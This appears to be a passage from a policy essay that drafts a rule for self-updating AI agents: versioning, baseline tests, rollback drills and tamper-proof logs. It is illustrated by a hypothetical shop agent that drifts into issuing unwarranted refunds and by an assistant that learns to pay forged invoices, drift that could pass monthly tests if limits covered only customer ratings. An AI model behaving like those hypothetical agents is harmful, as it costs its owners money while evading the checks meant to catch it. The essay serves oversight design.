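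In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that AI companies can't be trusted to write their own safety rules. The undefined term "substantial modification" is a fair example of what worries them. A regulator that doesn't yet know how to measure safety could still begin with duties that need no new science, such as keeping old versions, naming them in reports and practising rollback.

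### A sample requirement

A basic rule might apply to anyone who runs a self-updating agent for other people, if the agent can spend money, reveal personal data or control equipment. In plain words:

1. Give every version an identifier that covers its weights, memory and harness. Keep each version for 90 days, except for data that you have to delete.
2. Choose a fixed earlier version and declare how much worse the agent may become. Compare the two every month, and stop all updates if the agent exceeds a limit.
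3. Be able to put a working earlier version back into service within four hours. Prove it every three months with versions that someone else picks.
4. Keep a log that the agent can't alter. Report serious harm within 72 hours, and name the version.
5. You may install an urgent security fix before testing it, but test it within a week.

Suppose the shop's agent develops its refund habit two days after a monthly test and gives ten unwarranted $30 refunds a day. By the next test, 28 days later, the shop has lost $8,400. If the owner declared a limit on refunds, the test reveals the habit and the shop restores an earlier version the same day. Weekly tests would have capped the loss at about $2,100. If the owner declared limits only on customer ratings, the agent would pass every month.

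The draft also has two faults. The shop rents its model, so it can't keep the weights for 90 days. The rule should let the shop record the exact model name instead, and should require the vendor to keep that model available. Stopping all updates would also prevent the agent from saving a customer's new address, so the second point needs an exception for facts that affect only the customer who supplied them.

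A company that hosts personal assistants could follow the same rule by testing a sample of memory stores and saving each user's memory store separately. Users should also be able to restore their assistant's memory themselves, since they may be the first to notice a problem.

The rule doesn't apply to someone who runs an assistant on their own laptop, where an inspector could hardly enforce it. The assistant's publisher could still turn on automatic snapshots by default. If the assistant learns to pay forged invoices, a payment limit at the owner's bank will protect the owner better than any rule about versions, because neither the assistant nor its updates can change the limit.
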